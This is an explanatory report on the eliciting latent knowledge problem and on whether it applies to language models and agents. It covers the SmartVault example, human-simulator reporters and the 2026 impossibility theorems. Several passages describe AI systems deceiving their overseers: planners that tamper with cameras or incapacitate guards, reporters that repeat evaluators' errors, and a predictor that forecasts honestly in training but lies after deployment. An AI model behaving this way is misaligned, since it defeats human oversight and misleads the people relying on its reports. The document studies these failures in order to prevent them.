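# Does the eliciting latent knowledge setup apply to language models and end-to-end agents?

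## What is the eliciting latent knowledge problem?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend, set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper's concern is that people may come to rely on AI systems whose plans are too complicated to follow. They will then have to judge those plans by the results they can see, and some plans will produce results that look fine when the outcome is terrible. If the system's internal picture of the world contains the fact that would reveal this, people could ask about it, provided they can train the system to answer honestly.

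*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that a fact is "latent" for a party that has no measurement of it, and that in ELK the relevant party is whoever asks the question. In one of the paper's examples, developers have no measurement of the sunshine. They cannot make a training reward depend on it directly, so they have no direct way to reward true answers about it. The sunshine is latent in this sense whether or not the AI system can observe it.

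### The SmartVault

ARC's thought experiment concerns a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has a camera and a great many actuators (doors, traps, moving parts) that can stop even a sophisticated thief, but only in combinations too intricate for a person to work out. So the owner builds an AI system to operate them, and it works like this:

1. A predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. It outputs the footage that the camera would record if the vault carried those actions out.
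2. People watch the predicted footage and rate it. They cannot follow the actions, but they can see whether a diamond sits on the pedestal at the end.
3. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, which spares them from watching every candidate.
4. A planner searches through many action sequences, and the vault executes the one whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

Christiano and colleagues simplify the setup by having the vault choose all its actions at once and asking the reader to imagine a brute-force search. A practical system would replan as it went along and use additional trained networks to guide the search, and the latent knowledge problem would arise for each of those networks too. They leave out these complications because they do not think they change the basic picture.

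Now suppose that one of the candidate sequences slides a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the lens. From then on the footage shows a safe diamond, whatever happens in the room. If another sequence really defends the diamond but stops only nine thieves in ten, its predicted footage will sometimes show an empty pedestal, so the raters will score it lower and the planner will choose the picture. This requires no intent to deceive, since the planner is following its builders' instructions to find footage that people like. Making a measurement look good without making the measured thing good is called sensor tampering. Swapping the diamond for a convincing fake has the same effect.

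Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, but they don't rely on this. They dislike the idea of a world in which people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, and extra sensors may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough. Sending a guard to look has the same problem, because the guard is another sensor. In the worst case they have in mind, AI systems incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report. People could also refuse to build systems that pick incomprehensible plans by their predicted results, but if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will probably build them anyway.

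### In what sense the predictor "knows"

Once the picture slides into place, the camera's image no longer depends on the pedestal. A predictor that treated the camera as working normally would wrongly forecast footage of an empty pedestal after the theft. To predict the footage correctly, its computation must differ depending on whether the lens is clear or blocked by a picture. This difference is roughly what ARC means by "knowledge", and the proposal depends on the predictor having it. The proposal does not assume that the predictor is conscious, has goals or can lie.

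The inference that the predictor knows about the tampering is supported by its accuracy across many different plans, including plans in which the tampering fails, or in which the fake picture tears an hour later and exposes the empty pedestal. A single correct prediction is not enough, because a crude model that always forecast a diamond on a pedestal would get the tampered clip right by luck, without representing the tampering at all. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and rely on human judgment instead. They count an answer as a clear failure when the system understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The last condition is most plausible when the system correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event did not happen.

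To extract this knowledge, ARC adds a reporter. The predictor can be thought of as working in two stages. It first infers what is happening, then turns the result into video. The reporter is a second output, or "head", attached to the first stage. It uses that stage's computation to answer questions asked in ordinary language.

The raters can now watch the footage and also ask the reporter, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they give the plan a bad rating, even if they don't understand how the tampering worked. With an honest reporter, the planner can search as hard as before, but faking the footage no longer improves a plan's rating.

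### The baseline strategy and its two reporters

Training an honest reporter requires examples with correct answers. Nobody has these for the cases that matter most, because people watching a video that had been skillfully tampered with would label it wrongly. The first approach to try, which Christiano and colleagues call the baseline, is to train the reporter on easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI operates the actuators clumsily enough that people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. It may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People label these cases, and the reporter learns to match the labels. Its owners hope it will keep answering honestly when a much stronger planner replaces the weak one.

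The hope is reasonable because the predictor already has an internal model of the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions might be to translate that model into words. A reporter that does this is called a direct translator. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks which of the owner's phrases describes their location.

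Another reporter, which ARC calls the human simulator, would pass the same training. It takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

Let *d(x)* be the direct translator's answer in situation *x*, and *h(x)* the human simulator's. The training set contains only situations that people judge correctly, so if the predictor has its facts right, *d(x) = h(x)* for every *x* in the set and both reporters get a perfect score. They differ only in situations that a person watching the footage would misjudge, and there are no trustworthy labels for those. The following cases illustrate this for the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

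| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thief comes | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief hangs a crooked photograph before the lens and takes the diamond | A photograph with its edges showing | Yes | "No" | "No" |
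| The plan feeds the camera a flawless image while the diamond leaves | Diamond on pedestal | No | "No" | "Yes" |
| The plan swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, out of view | Diamond on pedestal | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The top three rows can serve as training data, but they do not distinguish the two reporters. The bottom two rows would, but a person labelling either one from the video would mistakenly write "Yes". If one of these mistakes gets into the training set, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator. If training then produces the human simulator, the planner is again rewarded for tampering, and the reporter's answers make the result look genuine.

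Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would find translation or simulation, and that there are intuitive reasons to expect each. Translation reuses work the predictor has already done. But the labels came from people looking at videos, so a simulation of those people is literally the correct account of how the labels were produced.

One repair is to have someone who knows the truth write the labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could find, and the operator exploits flaw 9. The observers think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates those observers now gives the wrong answer and gets a lower score. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred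 flaws still gets a perfect score, and it will still fail on an attack that exploits physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues go through a series of increasingly ambitious repairs, and for each they describe a bad reporter that the repair might not rule out.

### Ontology mismatch

*ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement of the Alignment Research Center's 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An ontology here is the set of concepts that a person or system uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between two such sets. The textbook example is an owner who thinks about solid objects and a predictor that calculates with atoms. A predictor might also forecast the behaviour of whole societies from principles that never refer to what any individual believes. Christiano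 and colleagues worry most about messier cases, where the predictor's internal workings do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

A mismatch matters because it can make the direct translator more complex than the human simulator. If a single number inside the predictor stands for "diamond on pedestal", the direct translator only has to look it up, and a training method that favours simple reporters will favour this one. If the predictor calculates with atoms, the translator needs a complicated function to get from atoms to diamonds, and that function grows as the predictor's model of the world gets more detailed. The human simulator stays the same size, since its complexity depends on the human. At some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and the same training method selects the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues work this out for predictors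 that reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them.

They do not claim to know how bad the mismatch will be in practice. When they wrote, they thought large language models might mostly use the same concepts as people, and that some of the models' processing might be quite alien and have no short explanation. They guessed that this mapping problem accounted for between 5% and 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

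### Narrow questions, and a very high bar

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks only for narrow elicitation, which means honest answers to what it calls "straightforward" questions. Such a question must already mean something to the person asking it, and its right answer must be unambiguous, so that anyone who understood what had happened would have to agree on it.

Christiano and colleagues use examples to show which answers they would accept from an AI. In one, someone secretly replaces a chair with a lookalike at 7:05, and the owner asks at 7:06 whether it is the same chair. An AI that says it is, and that nothing has happened to it, is plainly wrong, even if the AI describes the world in terms of physical fields and has no concept of a chair. In another, tiny machines in Bob's brain cause him to say "7" when Alice asks him for a random number. Christiano and colleagues would let the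 AI attribute the answer to chance, because Alice's picture of the world contains no better explanation. They set aside the borderline case of a thief who replaces a diamond atom by atom over many years.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that there is a good chance narrow answers would be enough to make powerful AI safe. If people can tell which plans leave them alive, healthy and free to grow wiser, they can postpone the hard questions about what a good future looks like. And if it is unclear whether the people in a predicted future are alive and well, something has already gone wrong with the plan. The report acknowledges that people's development could still go wrong in a vast number of ways without anything looking obviously wrong to them. It proposes a way to address this, but the case for narrow elicitation is weaker to the extent that the proposal fails.

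Although the questions are modest, ARC sets a strict standard for a solution. It treats research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a world in which the method yields a dishonest reporter. The breaker's world can be unlikely as long as it is coherent, and one such world is enough to reject the method. The method must also be competitive, meaning it can use only a little more computation than training the same system without safeguards. Otherwise a careless developer could outpace a careful one.

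The bar is this high for fear of running out of time. A method that works only while people can outwit their AI systems might fail soon after they no longer can, with little warning. Paul Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a worst-case solution exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offered prizes for ideas in early 2022, and reported that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions.

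When the breaker defeats the baseline strategy under these rules, this shows only that the strategy comes with no guarantee. A reporter trained this way may not turn out to be a human simulator in the systems people actually build, and Christiano and colleagues say this optimistic outcome is plausible. If someone handed them a powerful AI tomorrow, they would train many different reporters and distrust any plan for which even one reports tampering.

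### From the vault to today's systems

Current AI systems are made by a different process. A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Its weights are numbers adjusted during training, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers turn such a network into a product. They first produce a base model by training the network on enormous amounts of data, which for a language model means learning to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, using human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether code runs correctly.

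An assistant is a base model that developers have trained further to answer users in one helpful character. A reasoning model also learns to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. An AI agent acts on the world through tools such as a web browser or a command line. In an end-to-end agent, developers train the policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) directly on reward or demonstrations, and they train no separate component to predict what the sensors will show. To look inside any of these systems, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the system's activations.

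Recent papers apply ARC's terms to these systems. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying strengths of oversight, uses the direct translator and the human simulator to contrast what a model represents internally with what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes ELK as a search for patterns in activations that track the truth even when the model's output cannot be trusted. ARC meant the problem to be general, and Christiano and colleagues say their problem statement carries over almost word for word to agents that have no separate predictor.

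The problem statement may apply to language models and end-to-end agents more easily than the reasons for optimism do. In the SmartVault, one component's only job is to predict what the camera will show, and its accuracy is the evidence that it contains the facts. A separate planner chooses the actions, and a reporter only answers questions. Developers rarely build systems that way today. When a programmer asks a coding agent whether it fixed the bug, the answer comes from the same weights that chose the edits, and those weights may never have been trained to predict what an independent sensor would show. The open questions are whether such a system contains the kind of knowledge ARC's argument depends on, and whether anyone can train it to report that knowledge honestly.

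## What does a separate predictor supply that other systems may lack?

ARC's general statement of the problem does not require a separate predictor. Christiano and colleagues start from any model that a developer might train without safeguards, which they call the unaligned benchmark. This benchmark has an architecture *M* with adjustable parameters *θ*, a loss function *L* that measures how badly the model does at its task, and an optimisation algorithm that searches for parameters with a low loss. The task might be to forecast video, predict how people will label images, or do reinforcement learning in a real environment.

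To solve ELK for that benchmark, a researcher must supply a modified model that takes the same inputs, gives the same outputs, and can then answer a question in ordinary language. Training it should take about as much computation as training the original. The result must meet three conditions:

- It runs about as fast as the original.
- When nobody asks it anything, its loss is about as low as the original's.
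- When someone asks it a question, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The vault is therefore only an illustration. Christiano and colleagues chose a video predictor because it is the simplest case, and they note that a real network need not have separate parts for inferring what is happening and generating the footage.

The statement covers systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to lower the loss, provided that they have acquired some knowledge that helps them achieve a low loss. An accurate video predictor almost has to acquire such knowledge about the camera, but a policy trained on reward may or may not acquire it.

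### When does a model count as knowing something?

In place of a formal definition of knowledge, Christiano and colleagues give seven informal criteria. Suppose that a model receives input *x* and gives answer *A* to a question *Q*, when *A′* would have been better. There is a strong case that the model knew better if:

1. *Q* is plainly about something in the world, *Z*, both here and in the relevant training examples.
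2. *A* and *A′* are very different answers.
3. *Z* has observable effects, and the person asking roughly understands them.
4. The model understands how that person uses the relevant words, and would answer correctly wherever the person could work out *Z*.
5. *Z* matters to the loss. If *Z* had been different, different outputs would have scored well.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks *Z*, and the model gets a lower loss because of this.
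7. On input *x* in particular, the model's outputs score much better than they would have if *A* had been the right answer, and that same feature is the reason.

Researchers can use this list to judge a proposed counterexample, but they can't run it as a test on a network. Christiano and colleagues say they do not know how to check the criteria in an arbitrary case. A model might know something without meeting all seven criteria, and people could still dispute whether a model that meets them really knows it.

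The last three criteria connect knowledge to training. The vault's predictor meets them when *Z* is whether a picture covers the lens, because it cannot reliably predict the footage without tracking *Z*.

Now suppose the owner trains a controller end to end. It watches the camera, operates the actuators and earns a reward whenever the camera shows a diamond. After many break-ins, it has learned to respond to the alarm with a routine that happens to slide a picture in front of the lens. The controller only has to recognise the alarm and remember the routine. It would have earned the same reward if the routine had dropped the thief through a trapdoor, so whether the routine defends the diamond or fakes the footage makes no difference to what the controller should do. The fifth criterion therefore fails for the fact the owner wants to ask about.

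A more capable controller that has to improvise against unfamiliar thieves may well need to represent the lens and whatever is blocking it, and it could then meet all seven criteria. Both controllers earn their reward in the same way, so the owner cannot tell from the reward function which one they have.

### Four advantages of the vault's design

ARC's vault design seems to have four advantages over systems that have no separate predictor. This list and the table that follows it are this report's analysis, not ARC's.

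The predictor's loss covers whatever affects its observations. Christiano and colleagues make this concrete with a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that summarises a situation as a list of numbers, *z*. One part of the network sees the earlier footage and the planned actions, and gives a probability distribution over *z*, which is what it expects to happen. Another part also sees the later footage, and gives a distribution for what it thinks did happen. A third turns *z* into footage. Training minimises

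*loss = KL(expected z, inferred z) − log p(later footage | z)*

where KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the last term rewards the network for assigning high probability to the footage that the camera really recorded. If a hidden fact changes the footage, the network can lower its loss by including the fact in *z*. It gains nothing from a fact that never changes the footage under any plan in its training data. Christiano and colleagues add that developers may have to train the predictor in rounds, on increasingly sophisticated plans, before it can forecast the sophisticated ones.

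The predictor is also scored on the accuracy of its forecast, not on which plan the planner chooses, so its loss doesn't increase when the reporter answers "no" and the owner rejects the plan. But when an agent is rewarded for results, an honest "no" may lead its overseers to stop something that would have earned it reward. The 2026 impossibility theorems concern systems that are themselves agents.

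With a separate predictor, people can ask about a plan before anyone carries it out, because the predictor takes the plan as input. A policy usually produces only its next action. In ARC's general statement, the model answers questions after it has produced its other outputs, which for an agent are its actions. Overseers could hold back each action until they have heard the answer, but they would learn little from one keystroke or one moving door, and the policy may not have settled on its later actions yet. Christiano and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they consider asking an AI what would happen if it took one action now and another later. They are unsure whether this is a reasonable question, and find it plausible only because an agent that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities anyway, at least implicitly.

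Finally, a separate predictor provides a distinct place to attach a reporter. In the autoencoder, the part that draws the footage receives only *z*, so any fact that shapes the footage has to pass through *z*, which the reporter reads. Most networks have no such bottleneck. One of ARC's ideas resembles attaching a question-answering head at every layer and preferring the heads that branch off early, before the model has computed what people will see. Christiano and colleagues also describe a case in which this preference leads to the wrong reporter. A reporter that shares weights with the model may also reuse the model's information about how people answer questions.

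The table shows which of these advantages other systems have by construction, and what researchers would have to establish by experiment.

| System | Loss covers whatever affects observations | No stake in the plan | People can question a plan first | Separate place for a reporter | Left to experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault's predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether the reporter is honest |
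| Base model | For text only | Yes | If they describe it in words | No | Whether it tracks the events behind the text |
| Assistant | Only in its training as a base model | No | If they describe it in words | No | Whether its answers express what it learned as a base model |
| Reasoning model | Only in its training as a base model | No | If they describe it, or if the model writes its plan out first | No | Whether the written steps contain what it knows |
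| End-to-end agent | No | Only if it learns purely from demonstrations | If they hold its actions back | No | Whether it models its surroundings, and in how much detail |

A "no" in the table means that the design does not guarantee the advantage, though the system may still acquire something similar in training. Many coding agents belong in more than one row, because their developers start with a language model and train it further on reward.

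### Predictors that learn or plan internally

Even the vault's predictor has these advantages only if the network is as simple as ARC's sketch. Training selects for a low loss, and one way to achieve it is to run a learning or planning process inside the network, which Christiano and colleagues call learned optimisation. They do not think ordinary reasoning needs special treatment, because a direct translator can learn what a predictor's logical deductions mean and put them into words. A problem arises when the process inside the predictor creates or uses another model that is itself opaque.

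A predictor might identify the objects in the vault and then train a small model on the spot to simulate their collisions faster. That inner model may contain information that the rest of the predictor lacks. The reporter learned to translate the predictor's concepts but was not trained on this new model, so it needs an inner reporter, trained anew for each input.

If ELK has a solution that needs little computation, training an inner reporter would add little to the computation the predictor already uses to train a model for every input. It is harder to make sure that the inner reporter is honest. The outer reporter could learn to train an inner reporter that translates the inner model's knowledge, or one that gives the answers a person would give. Christiano and colleagues call an outer reporter that does the latter a "meta-human-simulator". ELK researchers work hard to avoid naive training,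 and minimising loss alone would not obviously lead a model to avoid it.

In another case, the predictor contains a model of the world and uses it to choose the outputs it expects to score best. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 follow-up to the original report, describes an extreme hypothetical version, a video predictor whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It forecasts accurately during training because it concludes that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. This predictor has a stake in which plan people choose, even though its developers trained it only to forecast accurately.

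Christiano and colleagues have three tentative ideas for such cases. The first is to train the system to locate the inner model and hand it to people, who then build a reporter for it themselves. The second is to require each answer to come with a certificate, which is evidence that the answer is good, such as proof that it came from the fastest function that does well on the training questions. The third is to change nothing, in the hope that whatever makes the outer reporter honest will make the inner one honest too. They doubt this would work on a predictor that plans, because a capable one can probably distinguish inputs that could have appeared in training from those that could not, and may behave very differently on the latter.

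ARC thought that its practical advice, to train many reporters and heed any that reports tampering, could plausibly work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for large enough models that learn or plan internally. This warning matters more for end-to-end agents than for the vault. If an agent has learned to choose actions by consulting an internal model of the world, it already resembles the planning predictor, except that it outputs actions instead of forecasts, so ARC's simple case would be a poor guide to it.

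### ARC's reasons for starting with the simple case

Christiano and colleagues started with the simple case, in which the predictor does not train its own models. If it does, researchers must get it to apply ELK to those models, which is hard to encourage before anyone knows what a solution to ELK looks like. They also thought they were more likely to find a method for the simple case and then discover that it carried over than to find a method that carried over and then discover that it solved the simple case.

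They were not confident that the two problems would separate cleanly. They distrusted research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other, since work on either problem alone could miss important difficulties. They also had very little idea how hard learned optimisation would be. It might become easy once the simple case was solved, or it might contain most of the difficulty.

By its 2022 follow-up, the Alignment Research Center had shifted almost entirely to one idea from the original report: looking for the reasons behind a model's predictions. This replaced the sequence of solving the simple case and then moving on to the nested one. Researchers would explain, from the network's weights and inputs, why it so often predicts an undisturbed diamond on training examples without tampering. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction on a new plan.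 If the usual explanation is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, it will not account for predicted footage of a picture of the diamond.

The same check might catch the paperclip predictor, whose forecasts depend on its beliefs about the world during training but on its strategy after deployment. One method could then handle both the simple case and a predictor that plans. It could also raise false alarms. If the training examples contain no robberies, a clever new defence of the diamond may look as suspicious as tampering. The post recommends experiments on detecting such anomalies over working on ELK directly, because the models of the time posed hard anomaly-detection problems but no hard instances of ELK.

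*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) still named ELK as one of two central subproblems, alongside keeping AI systems aligned in unfamiliar situations. *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by the organisation's returning executive director, describes a plan that applies to powerful neural networks in general. ARC hopes to explain mechanistically how these networks behave in training, use the explanations to predict how they will behave elsewhere, and build a better loss function from the predictions. The director still believes that explanations would help people define a loss by what causes the sensor readings, which is close to ELK's original aim. But ARC has spent little time on that recently, because the bottleneck is probably finding the explanations at all. The post does not revisit the decision to start with a simple predictor, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its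 most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

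## What can be proved when the system that answers is itself an agent?

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward, Paul Rapoport, Tom Everitt and Jon Richens drop ARC's separate predictor. They treat the system that answers questions as an agent that developers train by rewarding its answers, and ask when this training guarantees honest answers.

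On their definition, a solution to ELK is a training strategy that produces an agent that can answer questions about its environment, remains good at its original task, and is honest. The strategy includes everything developers choose: the reward, the data they collect, and the learning algorithm.

The theorems concern a single decision, the agent's answer. For an agent that also does work in the world, Friedl and colleagues suggest combining the reward for the work with the reward for the answers, for example by giving the agent whichever of the two is lower.

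### The weather reporter as a diagram

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. An arrow from a variable to a square means that the agent has that variable's value when it decides.

Their running example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The diagram contains these arrows:

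- The sunshine, *Y*, affects the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed, *M₁*, *M₂* and *M₃*.
- The measurements and the question, *Q*, lead to the agent's answer, *D*.
- The measurements, the question and the answer determine the reward, *U*.

In the diagram, a variable is observable for an agent if an arrow runs from it to the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. No arrow runs from *Y* to *D*, so the reporter can only infer the sunshine from the measurements. No arrow runs from *Y* to *U* either, since the reward cannot depend on what the developers don't observe.

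An agent may know more than its developers even when both receive the same data. For example, a drone might stream its laser scans to an operator who cannot interpret them, while the drone uses them to work out the shapes of nearby objects. The shapes are latent for both, but the drone can guess them much better.

The diagram also describes what happens when conditions change. For example, if the reporter moves to a hotter country, the average temperature might rise from 10°C to 20°C while the other causal relationships stay the same. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by the policy it would follow under each shift, and call it robustly capable if that policy is optimal in each case. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", the reporter learns of this, and its reward depends on the real wind. A robustly capable reporter stops repeating the reading and relies on the other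 measurements, or on how windy it usually is.

### When honest answers are true

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. To separate the two, Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real environment, *M\**, and another for the agent's model of it, *Mᴬ*. The answer *y* is honest if, for every alternative *ŷ*,

*Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)*

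where the probabilities come from *Mᴬ*. They take no position on whether such a system has a mind.

A football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside can make an honest but false call for two different reasons. The referee may lack correct information, as when linesmen who are right 99% of the time make a rare error and the referee repeats it. The referee may also have correct information and misuse it, as when the linesmen are perfect but the referee wrongly thinks they have taken bribes and overrules a correct report.

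Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both kinds of error. If the agent's observations determine the value of *Y*, then above some threshold of capability its best guess about *Y* is always correct, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

The proof starts from a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent close to optimal under every relevant shift must have a nearly accurate causal model. Let *δ* be the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The probabilities in its model differ from the real ones by at most a constant times *δ*. If the observations determine *Y*, the real probability of the true value is 1, so the agent's probability for it is at least 1 minus this bound. If the bound is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

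Developers can make honesty the best policy without meeting all these conditions. If video review corrects every wrong call and a referee's pay depends only on being right, the referee does best by reporting whatever seems most likely, even with a poor view or mistaken beliefs. Making honesty last is harder. An auction can get bidders to reveal what an item is worth to them because the auctioneer hands it over to the winner, but a deployed language model usually receives no reward for a particular answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

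### The evaluator's mistakes

Real developers have no infallible way to review answers, so Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator that rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator. This concept generalises ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator might be another program rather than a person.

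Their example is an agent that says whether code is correct and gets feedback from a human engineer. We can compare the two policies using invented numbers. Suppose the agent can tell whether any program works, and it earns one point each time it agrees with the engineer. The engineer correctly judges all 1,000 programs used in training. After training, the agent assesses 1,000 more, of which 600 work, 300 have bugs the engineer would catch, and 100 have bugs the engineer would miss.

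| Programs (invented numbers) | Policy | True answers | Points, if the engineer grades them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Honest | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training set | Evaluation simulator | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later set, with 100 missed bugs | Honest | 1,000 | 900 |
| Later set, with 100 missed bugs | Evaluation simulator | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose the developers had trained on the later set instead. An honest agent would then lose 100 points, so an agent that maximised its points would have to call the 100 faulty programs correct. More generally, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator (Theorem 5.1).

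A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Random slips don't meet this definition. If the engineer overlooked a random quarter of the 400 faulty programs, the agent would earn 300 points by answering "incorrect" for all of them and 100 by answering "correct", so honest answers would still score highest. For a yes-or-no question, the dishonest answer scores higher when the agent can identify a kind of bug that the engineer misses more than half the time.

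Under this reward, the best policy gives the evaluator's most likely verdict, and a robustly capable agent follows the best policy. By the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, the same agent also has an accurate model of the world, so its best guess is the answer most likely to be true. When the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from that guess, the agent gives an answer it does not believe.

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, concerns the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Even then, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator would err under some other conditions and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training data.

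To prove this, Friedl and colleagues define one goal that rewards the most likely truth and another that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both goals have the same optimal policies during training. An agent that pursues agreement perfectly under all conditions is therefore also optimal for the truth goal during training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. When the evaluator starts to err, this agent repeats the errors. It still has an accurate model of the world and all its skills, so it fails only because it pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. A more general lemma in the paper shows that this can happen whenever training fails to distinguish two goals that later diverge.

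The formal definition requires the wrong goal to produce "very suboptimal" behaviour under some shift, but it doesn't set a threshold. In the invented example, the simulator is still right about 900 of the 1,000 later programs, but it would be wrong about all of them if the shift consisted only of programs whose bugs the engineer misses. The theorem would still apply with a better engineer, as long as that engineer missed some bugs.

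### How much the theorems cover

Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee for developers who have no reason to expect one capable agent over another. This follows quite directly from the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define partly by what developers know: a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator or show that honest agents are rare.

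The abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But ordinary training may not satisfy the theorem's assumption. Gradient descent can favour one network over another that earns the same reward, because it reaches some solutions more easily. If this tendency, called an inductive bias, reliably favoured honesty, training on behaviour alone could succeed without contradicting the theorem.

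The results also differ in how well they fit agents that act. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 rely on Richens and Everitt's work, which assumes that a decision affects the reward only directly, without first changing the environment. This assumption fits an agent answering a question about finished code, but not a coding agent whose edits determine which tests pass. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to such cases. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need the assumption, because its proof only requires that a capable agent with the wrong goal could exist.

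That proof doesn't require the system to be an agent in the everyday sense either. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, a proposal for an AI that is honest by design. The same ambiguity arises for the vault's reporter under ARC's baseline strategy, so restoring the predictor would not remove this obstacle, although it might provide better evidence that the system knows the answer.

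Some of the paper's simplifications make the problem easier than it is. The agent and its developers share one set of variables, and each question refers clearly to one of those variables, so there is no ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard even to say what would count as an honest answer to a question about something absent from the agent's model. They also give the evaluator a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. These assumptions don't much weaken Theorem 5.2, a negative result, because training can fail to guarantee honesty even when everyone shares the same concepts. They matter more for Theorem 4.1, whose reassuring conclusion may not hold without them.

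### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Developers might hope to tell an honest agent from a simulator by watching it for long enough. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can learn this way. They assume that the observer can see the reward the agent is pursuing, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original environment. The environment then changes, and the observer tries to rule out some of the choices the agent could make in the new one.

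In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and the AI can't tell which kind it is treating. Two kinds have high blood pressure. In the existing data, both do well on treatment 1, and one also does well on treatment 0. Suppose a second drug sets everyone's blood pressure to the level those two kinds already had. The data don't show how the other three kinds would respond at that level.

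Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that fit the data equally well. In one, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose. The data establish only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points.

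Observing the agent in more environments can narrow this range. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, the data rule out nothing. The range also widens if the agent has learned a proxy goal, one that resembles the intended goal. If the proxy counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the real measure does, the range runs from −64 to +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy and the real measure are related, it runs from −100 to +100.

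In one paper's medical example, the goal is known but the agent's model of the world is not, whereas in the other paper's proof of Theorem 5.2, the agent's model is accurate but its goal is uncertain. Becoming more capable may therefore reduce the uncertainty about an agent's model without reducing the uncertainty about its goal.

An observer cannot infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour at all. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decision would have worked out equally well for someone if that person had belonged to another group. Any behaviour in the training environment is compatible both with the belief that group membership makes no difference and with the belief that it makes a large one.

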